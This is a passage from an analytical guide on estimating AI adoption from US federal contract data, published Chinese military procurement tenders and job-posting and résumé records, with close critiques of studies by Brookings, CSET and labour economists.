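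The Pentagon's later deals are even harder to trace. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In a letter to the department, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that it had released virtually no details of the contracts. An analyst should treat those agreements only as announcements until an award number or an obligation appears.

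### Adding up federal AI contracts

Three articles from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, try to total the federal government's AI contracts. The latest, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), covers 1,743 contracts dated from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The government had obligated $7.2 billion on them, and their potential value was $91.8 billion, 98.9 percent of it from the Defense Department. Obligations were about ten times the figure in the 2024 article, and potential value was about twenty times.

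#### Why the ceilings are so much larger

Obligations are just under 8 percent of potential value. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, where the government commits money mainly as it places orders. The contracts are also recent. A five-year contract signed in early 2026 had hardly started when the count ended.

Some ceilings may also appear more than once. The Department of War's notices for July 14, 2025 list four companies with contracts for construction work at the Pentagon, each with the same running total, $27,010,000, and the same maximum, $45,000,000. The companies probably share one ceiling. If so, adding up the entries would count $45 million as $180 million. Denford and colleagues don't say whether they removed such duplicates.

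One or two large contracts can also make up much of a total of ceilings. Microsoft's contract for the Army's augmented-reality goggles had a ceiling of $22 billion, according to Poulson. If the $91.8 billion included two contracts of that size, they would make up almost half of it, and without them potential value would have grown about tenfold since 2024 instead of twentyfold. Removing them would not change total obligations if the government had ordered nothing under either contract.

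The defense share would barely change, because civilian agencies' contracts have a combined potential value of only about $1.1 billion. But that share, 98.9 percent, is still a poor measure of where the government uses AI. Defense has 76 percent of the contracts, and civilian agencies get much of their AI through offers that cost almost nothing.

Contract ceilings can inflate a total. In *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) found 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. The government had obligated nothing on any of them, yet their combined potential value was $4.14 billion, nearly all of the $4.2 billion that the article added to the earlier total. Larson and colleagues treat potential value as a sign of the government's "future appetite" for AI, but they also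 suspect that officials set these ceilings at the largest sum they had authority to sign for. If so, the ceilings are very weak evidence of the officials' plans for AI.

#### How fast obligations grew

Obligations rose tenfold, from $675 million to $7.2 billion, but the two sums cover different lengths of time. The larger sum, from the 2026 article, covers about 30 months. The 2024 article dates the contracts behind the smaller sum to the single year ending in August 2023, while the 2026 article dates the same contracts to January 2022 through September 2023, or about 20 months. Measured per month, obligations grew about sevenfold if the smaller sum covers 20 months, or fourfold if it covers 12.

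That correction assumes that the $675 million is all from new contracts, but it probably includes money from older ones. The 2024 article counts 657 Defense Department contracts but only 489 new contracts in the whole government, so the 657 must include older contracts. The dollar total seems to include them too. In the two main industry codes, the article lists $383 million obligated on new contracts and $224 million on old ones, which together make up most of the $675 million. Subtracting the earlier study's $261 million from the $675 million leaves about $414 million for new contracts.

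The 2026 figures, by contrast, look like a fresh batch. NASA's count fell from 115 contracts to 71, which a running total wouldn't normally do. At $7.2 billion over 30 months, the latest pace is about $2.9 billion a year:

| Obligations on the 2024 batch | Length of the batch | Pace per year | Growth to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $675 million, if all of it is new | 12 months | $675 million | 4 times |
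| $675 million, if all of it is new | 20 months | $405 million | 7 times |
| $414 million, without older contracts | 12 months | $414 million | 7 times |
| $414 million, without older contracts | 20 months | $248 million | 12 times |

The lower two rows are more likely, so annual obligations probably grew sevenfold to twelvefold. The published tenfold figure falls in that range only because its two errors roughly cancel.

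Even this range may be too high. The government obligates more money to contracts as they age, and the oldest contracts in the 2026 batch had 30 months to accumulate obligations, compared with 12 or 20 months for the oldest in the 2024 batch. A fairer test would compare the amount obligated on each contract one year after signing.

The number of contracts grew much more slowly, from 489 in 12 or 20 months to 1,743 in 30, so the yearly rate grew only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. Average obligations per contract rose from roughly $850,000 to $4.1 million. The growth in obligations therefore comes mostly from larger contracts, and a few very large ones could account for much of it. Like Deltek's budget totals, these figures include the full value of contracts in which AI is a small part of the work.

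#### Problems with the baseline

The earliest article in the series, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, reported 663 contracts over five years and more than $1 billion in spending in a single industry code. The later articles give the same study's totals as 472 contracts, $261 million obligated and a potential value of $355 million, without explaining the change. If the original spending figure was right, the growth reported in 2024 would be much smaller.

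The search for "AI" may also have matched company names. The vendor with the most contracts in the 2022 article is AI Solutions, with 56 at NASA and 10 at the Defense Department. AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences come next. A company with "AI" in its name might be doing AI work, but confirming that requires reading the contracts. This matters most for NASA, where one vendor could make up half of the total.

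The 2026 article has errors of its own. It reports that defense's potential value rose by 1,605 percent, but its totals show a rise from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, or about 2,000 percent. Its dollar figures for industry codes match those in the 2024 article and include only $383 million of obligations on new contracts, so they can't describe most of a $7.2 billion total.

#### Pilots or regular use

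Larson and colleagues interpreted the 2024 data as a shift from experimentation to implementation. Their main evidence was the many large contract ceilings against which the government had not yet obligated any money. They also noted that research services and the information industry, which includes software, had become about even in potential value, at $1.9 billion and $2.2 billion. However, research services had $366 million in obligations, while information had only $17 million.

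Two years later, Denford and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the 2024 article, concluded that the government was "still in the experimental phase". They based this largely on the number of small vendors, as 87 percent of firms had only one or two contracts. That is weak evidence too, because a firm with one contract may supply a system that a whole department uses every day. They also found more fixed-price contracts, which they took as a sign that buyers now understand the work well enough to agree on a price in advance. None of these measures can establish how far the government had moved beyond pilots, but usage figures or a count of renewed contracts could.

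### What the databases miss

Public databases leave out classified awards. For its 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Defense Department. The public record of military AI is therefore incomplete by an unknown amount, and a search that finds no contracts is not evidence that the military hasn't bought AI.

Searching a contract database by recipient also misses subcontracts. It finds only the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, which may pass much of the work to others. In 2020 Tech Inquiry, a research group that Poulson founded, searched subcontract data and found thousands of military and law-enforcement deals with large technology companies, most of them with Microsoft. Many went through little-known middlemen. The study is old and covered far more than AI, but agencies still buy through middlemen.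 In September 2025 the Department of Transportation bought Google's Workspace office software for a workforce of more than 50,000, but a search for awards to Google would not find the contract. It is with a reseller called Carahsoft and runs for five years with a ceiling of $89 million, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation awards Google major contract after ‘OneGov’ deal* (2025).

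Subcontract data can also contain false entries. Poulson describes two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI that a security researcher inserted to show it was possible. Both were still in the official data in 2026. Several years earlier, Poulson had found a supposed $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself, whose description named a homeless shelter. The government later removed that entry. An analyst should confirm any surprising subaward with the prime contractor, or at least with a second record.

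Agencies can also get AI in software they bought for another reason. GAO found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, had bought software for tracking building maintenance. The vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for, so whoever wrote the contract description would have had no reason to mention AI.

Near-free offers add almost nothing to spending totals, however widely agencies use them. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to every federal agency at $1 for a year, according to GSA (2025). Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for the same price, and xAI charged $0.42 per agency for its Grok models. GSA later said that its AI deals had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion. The savings figure presumably depends on what the agencies would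 have paid at ordinary prices, so it measures use no better than the $1 fee does.

Even OpenAI's new usage charges may be hard to trace, because agencies can order directly or through resellers and cloud marketplaces. Some charges may appear under a reseller's name or inside a general cloud order, so counting only direct payments to OpenAI will give too low a figure.

### Checking contracts against lists of AI systems

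Official inventories of AI systems can fill some of these gaps, because an agency can list a tool regardless of its cost or supplier. But a 2023 GAO audit found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had compiled one. The 2025 federal inventory is much larger, but not necessarily more accurate.

GAO's 2026 review shows how much work it takes to connect a system to its contracts. The auditors chose 13 AI purchases, nine civilian and four military, at four agencies. For the civilian ones, they started from public inventories and news reports, then asked officials whether each system had a contract. One system was not in the public inventory, and GAO learned of it only because agency leaders suggested it. The 13 purchases involved 44 contracts and agreements, so counting contracts would have overstated the number of systems more than threefold.

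Agencies have retired three of the 13. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicide risk, after deciding that the improvement didn't justify the extra cost. The tool never went into production. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) retired one system that assessed disaster damage from aerial images and another that helped draft local disaster plans. GAO chose its cases for variety, so three in 13 is not a failure rate for federal AI in general. All three left contract records that would look like adoption without a later check.

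A renewal is usually good evidence that a buyer wants to keep a product, but it doesn't guarantee another year of use. GAO reports that FEMA had recently chosen to keep using the vendor of the damage-assessment system for another 12 months. By February 2026, officials said that FEMA had retired the system.

A contract may have no matching inventory entry because the system is exempt from reporting or still in development, or because the agency left it out. An inventory entry with no matching contract may describe a tool the agency built itself, got free or bought through a reseller. An analyst can ask the agency about these mismatches, and the answers are often more useful than either source's total.

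Britain has a public register where government bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. That November, The Guardian reported that no department had added an entry since the requirement began, although public bodies had awarded dozens of contracts for AI and algorithmic services. By January 2025 the register had 33 entries, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. At that point, contract records covered purchases by British public bodies better than the register covered use.

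## Reading the published tenders of a secretive military

China discloses far less than the United States about how it spends its military budget. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, had an official budget of $209 billion when researchers examined it in 2021. About $86 billion of that was for equipment, with no further breakdown, so outsiders can't follow a Chinese AI program from budget request to payment. But the PLA needs suppliers, including companies that have never worked for it, so it posts thousands of notices online to ask for bids and announce winners. These notices are evidence that the PLA bought something or wanted to, but not that it used what it bought.

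Most of the systematic work on them comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.

### From notices to a dataset

Researchers start by collecting every notice they can reach. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, draws on 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. The PLA had marked about a quarter of them confidential or secret, leaving little to read in those notices. The share marked this way was about half for technology requirements, 30 percent for bid solicitations and 12 percent for contract awards. Collections can also have accidental gaps. CSET's later set of awards is missing a batch from the first four months of 2023.

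The next step is to pick out the notices that involve AI. In 2020 CSET searched contract names for 14 broad terms, but "learning" also matched military education and "automatic" matched ordinary machinery. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used hundreds of keywords and a small OpenAI language model, which judged each notice separately. A person decided only when the two disagreed, so a mistake that both made would go unnoticed. Such mistakes are likely to be false positives, because the paper's definition covers anything that "may involve" AI, including data collection. The title words that count toward AI are also broad, and include "data", "server" and "experiment". The definition leaves out medical systems, so it would miss a hospital's diagnostic software.

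The choice of filter can greatly change the number of AI tenders counted. The data company Datenna has more than 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flags 1,617 of them, using the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". CSET, using a broader filter, found more than five times as many requests in two years alone.

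The language model then translates each notice and extracts details such as the price and the winner. Some words are ambiguous in important ways. For example, the Chinese term for "target" can mean something to shoot at or just an object for a sensor to detect. CSET's researchers checked some of the translations by hand and consulted the Chinese text of the notices they analyzed closely.

Classification is the last step and requires the most judgment. A request for an "algorithm" that tracks satellites might involve machine learning or only orbital mechanics, and CSET included such cases. It also assumed that requests about the sea had a military or security purpose, though the same data can serve weather forecasting or research. Counting the winners also takes some judgment. McFaul and colleagues reduced 1,747 winning names to 1,560 organizations, apparently by merging subsidiaries into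 their parents.

### The 2020 contracts

*Harnessed Lightning* focuses on 18,354 public contract awards. A search using 14 terms matched 523 of them, and the researchers discarded 180 as irrelevant. The remaining 343, or 1.9 percent of the awards, were related to AI or autonomy. The largest group, 121 contracts, was for "intelligent" or autonomous vehicles, and another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance. Only 205 had a price. The prices ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data, and averaged $240,000.

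CSET then applied the 1.9 percent to the PLA's $86 billion equipment budget and estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. This assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of public contracts. At $240,000 each, all 343 AI contracts would total only about $82 million, or roughly $123 million over a full year. More than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion is therefore inferred spending on purchases that CSET did not see.

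CSET reasonably calls the figure a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and the data exclude most research spending. But the estimate could also be too high. If most of the equipment budget goes to ships, aircraft and missiles with little AI in them, the true share could be well below 1.9 percent. The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. State-owned defense companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded most of the 18,354 contracts. Among the PLA's own service branches, about one contract in 20 was related to AI, and applying that share to the same budget would give $4.3 billion.

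The estimate also supports CSET's conclusion that Chinese military spending on AI was probably on par with American spending. The Chinese range was $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, and its upper figure came from an earlier study of research spending. The American range was $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since over a third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, it is fairer to compare the Chinese range with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On that basis, the PLA was probably spending less than the US military.

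A later comparison by CSET covers the same months and avoids budget estimates. It counts 300 American military AI contracts with 249 vendors and 119 Chinese ones with 102 vendors. The two militaries were buying similar things, notably autonomous vehicles and surveillance tools, and neither seemed to be buying much AI for command and control. Universities won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts and 3 percent of the American ones.

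The two countries publish different things, so the gap between 300 US contracts and 119 Chinese ones doesn't show that the US was buying more. The Chinese count is also about a third of the 343 in the earlier study, so CSET must have selected the contracts differently. The mix of purchases is more useful than the totals, though it comes from eight unusual months early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Awards and requests in 2023 and 2024

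McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. About three-quarters included prices, which totaled $535.5 million. Comparing that total with the $7.2 billion the US government had obligated on AI contracts by March 2026 would mostly show differences in how much the two governments publish.

The study is mainly about suppliers. The organizations that won the most contracts were still state-owned companies and research institutions with long military ties, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation with 90. But 243 of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were "nontraditional vendors", firms that don't report state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Their contracts averaged $170,000, compared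 with $747,000 for state-owned companies.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal from the same two years. Requests contain much more detail than awards. One unit wanted a deepfake system that would draw on source material in at least ten languages, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for ways to detect submarines, an area where the US has an advantage.

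| | 2020 awards | 2023–24 awards | 2023–24 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related notices | 343 | 2,857 | More than 9,000 |
| Period | 8 months | 24 months, with a gap in the first four | 24 months |
| Filter | 14 keywords, then sorting by hand | Hundreds of keywords and a language model | Same method as for the awards |
| Average price, where known | $240,000 | $256,000 | No figure, but many were small |
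| What a notice proves | A supplier won | A supplier won | A unit wanted bids |

The monthly number of awards appears to have roughly tripled between the first two columns, but much of the increase could come from the wider filter, so it isn't a usable growth rate. McFaul and colleagues made a like-for-like comparison, counting 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16 percent rise, but it is 20 percent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent.

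Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was experimenting, with low expectations for any single project. That is probably right for a new targeting algorithm, and many military prototypes never get past the experimental stage. It is less convincing for the base-security systems in the same data. One request was for more than 1,000 cameras, and guards could be using equipment like that every day within months of delivery. A small budget and a short deadline can indicate an off-the-shelf product as well as a prototype.

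The researchers found no requests for major weapons and had no classified documents. They chose not to count requests by technique or military task because some notices were too vague and others fitted several categories. This avoids false precision, but without counts, readers cannot test the study's claim that the PLA emphasizes AI for countering American strengths. The claim depends on the impressions of three American researchers, who may have been quicker to notice requests related to the US.

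Probasco and colleagues say that the requests can't show whether the PLA adopted anything. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, the same three researchers make a stronger claim, that "the PLA is delivering". Their first example is its development of drone swarms, though they acknowledge that developing drones is much easier than using them well in battle.

### Why awards divided by requests is not a success rate

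With 2,857 awards and about 9,000 requests from the same years, it is tempting to conclude that 32 percent of requests succeeded. The division doesn't work, for several reasons:

- One project can produce several requests. CSET's set includes notices of an intention to buy, requests for quotations and open tenders, and a single purchase might generate all of them.
- Some awards never had a public request. The award data includes sole-source purchases, in which the PLA picks a supplier without competition.
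- The dates don't line up. Some awards from early 2023 answered requests from 2022, and some requests from late 2024 led to awards in 2025.
- Secrecy and missing data remove different shares of each. The PLA may publish a request and then not publish the award.
- The filter had more text to work with in the requests, so it may have recognized AI more often there than in a short award notice.

Suppose the PLA posts 100 requests for 60 projects and awards contracts for 50 of them. It publishes 30 of those awards, along with five sole-source awards that had no request. Dividing published awards by requests gives 35 percent, but the PLA found a supplier for 83 percent of the 60 projects. With different numbers, the calculated figure could be too high instead.

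To calculate a real award rate, an analyst would have to match each request to its award, by project number or by buying unit and title, and give every request the same amount of time, perhaps a year, to lead to an award. Even then, the rate would measure only how often the PLA found a supplier. To find out whether the product worked, the analyst would need acceptance records or repeat orders, which are rare in public Chinese data.

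### Official ambitions and the PLA's own doubts

Chinese doctrine describes military modernization as three overlapping phases: "mechanization" (modern machinery), "informatization" (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI and related technologies). The last term entered China's defense white papers in 2015, and CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that in 2017 Xi Jinping called on the PLA to speed up the process.

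The 2020 contracts suggest that the PLA was acting on its ambitions for AI, but slowly. CSET concluded that AI made up a small fraction of the PLA's purchasing. By 2023 and 2024, the PLA's requests for AI covered every domain from undersea to space. That range is good evidence of broad interest but weaker evidence of the transformation that official language describes, since many small projects can change very little in the field.

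*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, collects some of PLA writers' own doubts about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models anyone can download. Experts at a PLA artillery and air-defense academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. DeepSeek's more compact V3 model reasoned less well and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as choosing targets too aggressively. Defense institutes also complained of unstable response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Many of the same institutions favor using DeepSeek, which makes their criticisms more credible.

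In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) reports that the military's newspaper has long promised that AI can't replace commanders, but questions whether that promise can be kept. Probasco and colleagues found many tenders for decision-support systems, and they suggest that the PLA may want them partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. But the tenders don't settle the question, because a unit would write much the same request whether it meant the system to advise its commanders or to overrule them.

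### The tenders that name DeepSeek

A request that names a commercial model is easier to interpret than one for an "intelligent" system, because it clearly involves AI. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, was selling AI hardware, so a contract that mentions DeepSeek may really be for servers.

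Cheung and Lau add that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would be about nine million a year. That is far higher than the other collections suggest. CSET's 66,207 notices average about 270 a day, and Datenna's records roughly 400. At those rates, a few dozen notices would still be well under 1 percent of the total, but a far larger share than at 25,000 a day.

In its own review, reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, or establish that all the products had been built.

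McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes several requests in more detail. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". That May a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the US bars from export to China, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but the evidence better fits their caution that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of military AI.

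A November 2026 report on Chinese military AI by two committees of the US House of Representatives may also draw on the Anhui request. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a summary on the trade site ChinaTechNews, mentions "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in cyber ranges, the same phrases McFaul and Bresnick quoted. If both come from one notice, the House report adds no independent evidence on that point. According to the headline, the PLA already uses AI, but the procurement records in the article show it looking for servers that could run the models.

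Tenders can also undercount DeepSeek, since a unit that already has suitable servers can download and run a model without publishing anything.

### Unrepresentative, planted or deleted

The most serious objection to this research is that public notices are a biased sample. The PLA hides its most sensitive purchases, and CSET believes the PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry. This bias will tend to exaggerate the role of private firms, which weakens the finding that nontraditional vendors won the most contracts. It will also make the average project look smaller and more commercial than it is. Collecting more public notices wouldn't fix this. The data is better for showing that a PLA unit wanted a particular thing than for estimating what share of the PLA's effort went into it.

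The PLA could also plant false notices, since it knows that foreigners read them. McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organizations among the bidders. Faking the whole record would take a lot of work, and thousands of fictitious projects would waste the time of the suppliers the PLA is trying to attract. But it could easily plant a few, and foreign analysts are most likely to quote the striking ones. An alarming request that appears only once therefore needs more checking than a routine one that many units repeat.

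Analysts can check a contract by confirming that the supplier exists and makes the product. *Harnessed Lightning* connects a 2020 order for autonomous underwater vehicles to Tianhe Defense, which advertises one it says can dive below 200 meters. McFaul and colleagues found that a Nanjing institute's contracts, including one for $5.1 million, closely matched the products on its website. These matches make the purchases more believable, but the sellers wrote the advertisements, and the military may leave a real product in storage.

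Patents and research papers provide a check on the tenders. Reuters found that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with defense ties had filed 35 patent applications citing Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 citing Huawei's equivalent, which is consistent with the tenders asking for Nvidia hardware. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes PLA patent applications for using generative AI in intelligence work, such as processing satellite images. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a later Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, concludes that military researchers had trained Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Papers like these are evidence of laboratory work, which is a step beyond a request for bids but well short of regular use.

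Images can sometimes confirm that equipment exists. In November 2024 the PLA published a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. State media had already released images of armed robot dogs in military drills, so the idea had some basis in real equipment. But Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had filled the order, and the images don't show how much the dogs could do without an operator. State media also chooses which images to release, so the images are not fully independent of the tender.

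Finally, published tenders can disappear from the web. The 9,000 requests behind *China's Military AI Wish List* are no longer online, and CSET doesn't cite individual documents, partly because they are sensitive, though it invites readers with questions to get in touch. CSET released the raw data on the 343 contracts in its 2020 study, so outsiders can recount those, but they would need their own saved copies to recount the requests. Datenna's archive covers the same years and may contain many of the missing requests.

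Deletions also make trends hard to interpret. If the number of AI notices falls next year, the PLA may be buying less AI or publishing less about it. One way to tell is to track routine purchases by the same units. CSET's 2020 collection includes contracts for toilet seats and ball bearings. If notices like those disappear at the same rate, the PLA has probably become more secretive about all its purchases.

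## Using job postings and staff records

An organization that builds AI, or connects bought AI to its own systems, usually has to advertise for people who can do that work. The ads list skills, teams and locations, often months before there is a product or a result to report. Hiring is also stronger evidence than a press release, because it commits the organization to paying salaries. Job postings and staff records measure the building and integrating of AI, but they are a poor measure of how many people use it, especially now that many tools need no specialists.

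### Counting AI vacancies

The simplest method is to count job postings that ask for AI skills. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) does this for nearly all US online vacancies from 2010 to 2018, using data that Burning Glass (now Lightcast) gathered from about 40,000 websites. Its main measure counts postings that name any of 33 skills, such as machine learning or speech recognition. It leaves out the information and professional services sectors, where many firms sell AI instead of using it.

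Acemoglu and colleagues also used the occupations each workplace was hiring for in 2010–12 to estimate how much of its work AI could do. A workplace one standard deviation more exposed to AI, roughly the gap between finance and mining, increased its AI postings by about 15 percent more. On two of their three measures of exposure, more exposed workplaces also cut their other hiring. They could not detect any effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

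A fixed list of skills can miss relevant postings. This one includes Keras, a software library for building neural networks, but not TensorFlow, the better-known library that Keras often runs on. A posting that named only TensorFlow would not have counted.

### Counting AI workers

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, derived their list of AI-related skills from 180 million US job postings. For each of about 15,000 skills, they calculated the share of postings asking for that skill that also mentioned AI, machine learning, language processing or computer vision. The share was 90 percent for TensorFlow and 0.3 percent for Microsoft Office.

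Each posting's score was the average of its skills' scores, and any posting above 0.1 counted as an AI job. Long lists of ordinary skills therefore lower the score. A posting that listed TensorFlow and nine skills like Microsoft Office would score 0.093 and not count.

Babina and colleagues then searched for the 67 most AI-related terms in a database of 535 million résumés and online profiles from around the world. At US public companies, the share of staff in AI jobs rose from 0.04 percent in 2007 to 0.29 percent in 2018. Outside the technology sector, companies where that share rose by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 had about 20 percent more growth in sales and 18 percent more in employment.

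This result and the finding that exposed workplaces cut hiring can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Acemoglu and colleagues compared workplaces by how much of their work AI could do, while Babina and colleagues compared companies by how many AI workers they had. A company may have no AI staff even if AI could do a lot of its work.

In 2018, AI jobs made up 0.8 percent of public companies' postings, almost three times their share of staff. Any fast-growing job takes a larger share of postings than of staff, because postings are one year's openings while staff includes people who joined decades ago. The gap therefore doesn't mean that companies filled only a third of their AI vacancies.

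Unlike job postings, résumés show who was actually hired, and they include AI workers who joined when a company bought their employer. But people update them late, which is why Babina and colleagues stopped at 2018 although their data came from 2021. People also write their own job descriptions, and may add AI to them when it is in fashion. The rank correlation between companies' AI shares in postings and in résumés was only 0.48 in 2018, though Babina and colleagues call the two measures highly correlated. That is good enough for studying thousands of companies, but an analyst judging one company should check both sources.

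### Testing the method on generative AI

Both studies end before ChatGPT was released. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) contains the best later test of postings. For each broad group of occupations, they compared the share of 2024 postings that mentioned generative AI with the share of workers who reported using it in surveys. The correlation was 0.72, but the shares in postings were lower. Postings therefore seem useful for ranking occupations by generative AI use, but not for estimating how many people use it.

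Schubert (2026) offers a weaker check in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, finding that industries that mention generative AI more in job postings also discuss using it more on earnings calls. But companies choose what to say in both, and talk on earnings calls is an unreliable guide to AI staffing. Schubert treats postings as a record of formal hiring and official practice, which would miss employees experimenting on their own.

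A Danish study explains why counting specialists works better for measuring the adoption of older kinds of AI. *Who Adopts AI* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked surveys of firms to government records of their employees. Firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to use machine learning and similar technologies, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. Roughly half of the surveyed firms used generative AI by 2024, and a résumé search would miss many of them because they would have no machine-learning engineers.

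The public trackers of AI postings also disagree. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of US postings that mentioned AI skills at 2.6 percent for 2025. Indeed's share was 4.2 percent at the end of that year, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, and its *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) reports 5.4 percent by the end of April 2026. Part of the gap is timing, since Lightcast's figure covers a whole year and Indeed's are later points in a rising trend. Indeed also counts general mentions of "AI", while Lightcast looks for skills.

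What each tracker counts also changes over time. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Lightcast revises its skill list every year and counts a posting as an AI job if it includes even one skill on the list. The latest revision added 24 skills, so some of the growth in AI postings may come from the longer list. Indeed's AI share rose until early 2022 because of machine-learning jobs, fell as that hiring declined, and has risen since mid-2023 because of generative AI, so the same percentage in 2022 and 2024 would represent quite different jobs.

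### Reading one organization's hiring

For a single organization, an analyst can read the ads instead of counting keywords. Most fall into one of these groups:

| Kind of posting | Typical duties | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Train new models, design algorithms | The organization is developing AI, perhaps to sell |
| Integrator | Connect a model to the claims system, monitor its errors | It is putting AI into its own operations |
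| User | Draft reports with a named assistant | It expects ordinary staff to use AI |
| Bare mention | "Join our AI-driven company" | Very little |

Job postings for generative AI integrators, the workers who implement or operate the technology, are the best evidence of adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched almost 200 million US postings for generative AI terms, then used a language model to identify the jobs that were about this work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one such job. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms in the study but about 16 percent of the employment. However, one posting is a low threshold for counting a firm as an adopter, and it doesn't distinguish a company-wide rollout from a pilot.

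Job titles are a less reliable sign of AI adoption than the duties listed in a posting. Gulati and colleagues reproduce an ad from the drug company Lilly for a "GenAI - UX Designer", but most of the duties shown are ordinary design work, such as building prototypes and user interfaces. Another ad, from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, is for an "Innovation Integration Specialist". The title doesn't mention AI, but the job includes putting AI into the company's operations. Indeed Hiring Lab found that about a quarter of the postings it examined mentioned AI but gave little context for how it would be used in the job.

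Some job postings mention AI for reasons unrelated to the job. Wilson (2026) reports in *Ontario* that the share of the province's postings that mention AI has tripled. Much of the rise may be due to a provincial law that, since January 2026, has required many employers to disclose in their ads whether they use AI to screen applicants. Screening software is a real use of AI, but an analyst who counted these ads as demand for AI skills would badly overestimate that demand.

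The next step is to compare AI postings with all hiring. Suppose a bank advertises 800 jobs one year and 400 the next, with 40 mentioning AI each year. The AI share doubles from 5 to 10 percent, although the number of AI jobs advertised hasn't changed. In Australia, ads that mention AI skills rose 72.6 percent in the year to October 2026 while all job ads fell 6.4 percent, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. The AI share therefore rose by about 84 percent, partly because other hiring fell.

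Suppose that 2 of the bank's latest 40 postings are for researchers, 6 are for integrators, 12 are for users, and the other 20 only mention AI. Nine months later, professional profiles show five new employees in the eight researcher and integrator posts. The other three posts may be unfilled, or the people in them may not have updated their profiles. The records support the claim that at least five people joined the bank to build or integrate AI, but not the much larger claim that 10 percent of the bank's hiring is for AI.

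### When hiring records mislead

Unfilled posts make an organization look more advanced than it is. An ad that reappears every few months may mean the employer can't find anyone or isn't trying very hard. A filled post usually leaves other traces, such as a new profile or ads for jobs under the new manager.

Outsourcing has the opposite effect. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may understate AI activity at workplaces that use outside AI workers. For example, a hospital that pays a consultancy to install a diagnostic system may never advertise an AI job itself, even if the consultancy advertises dozens. Contract records are the better source in such cases.

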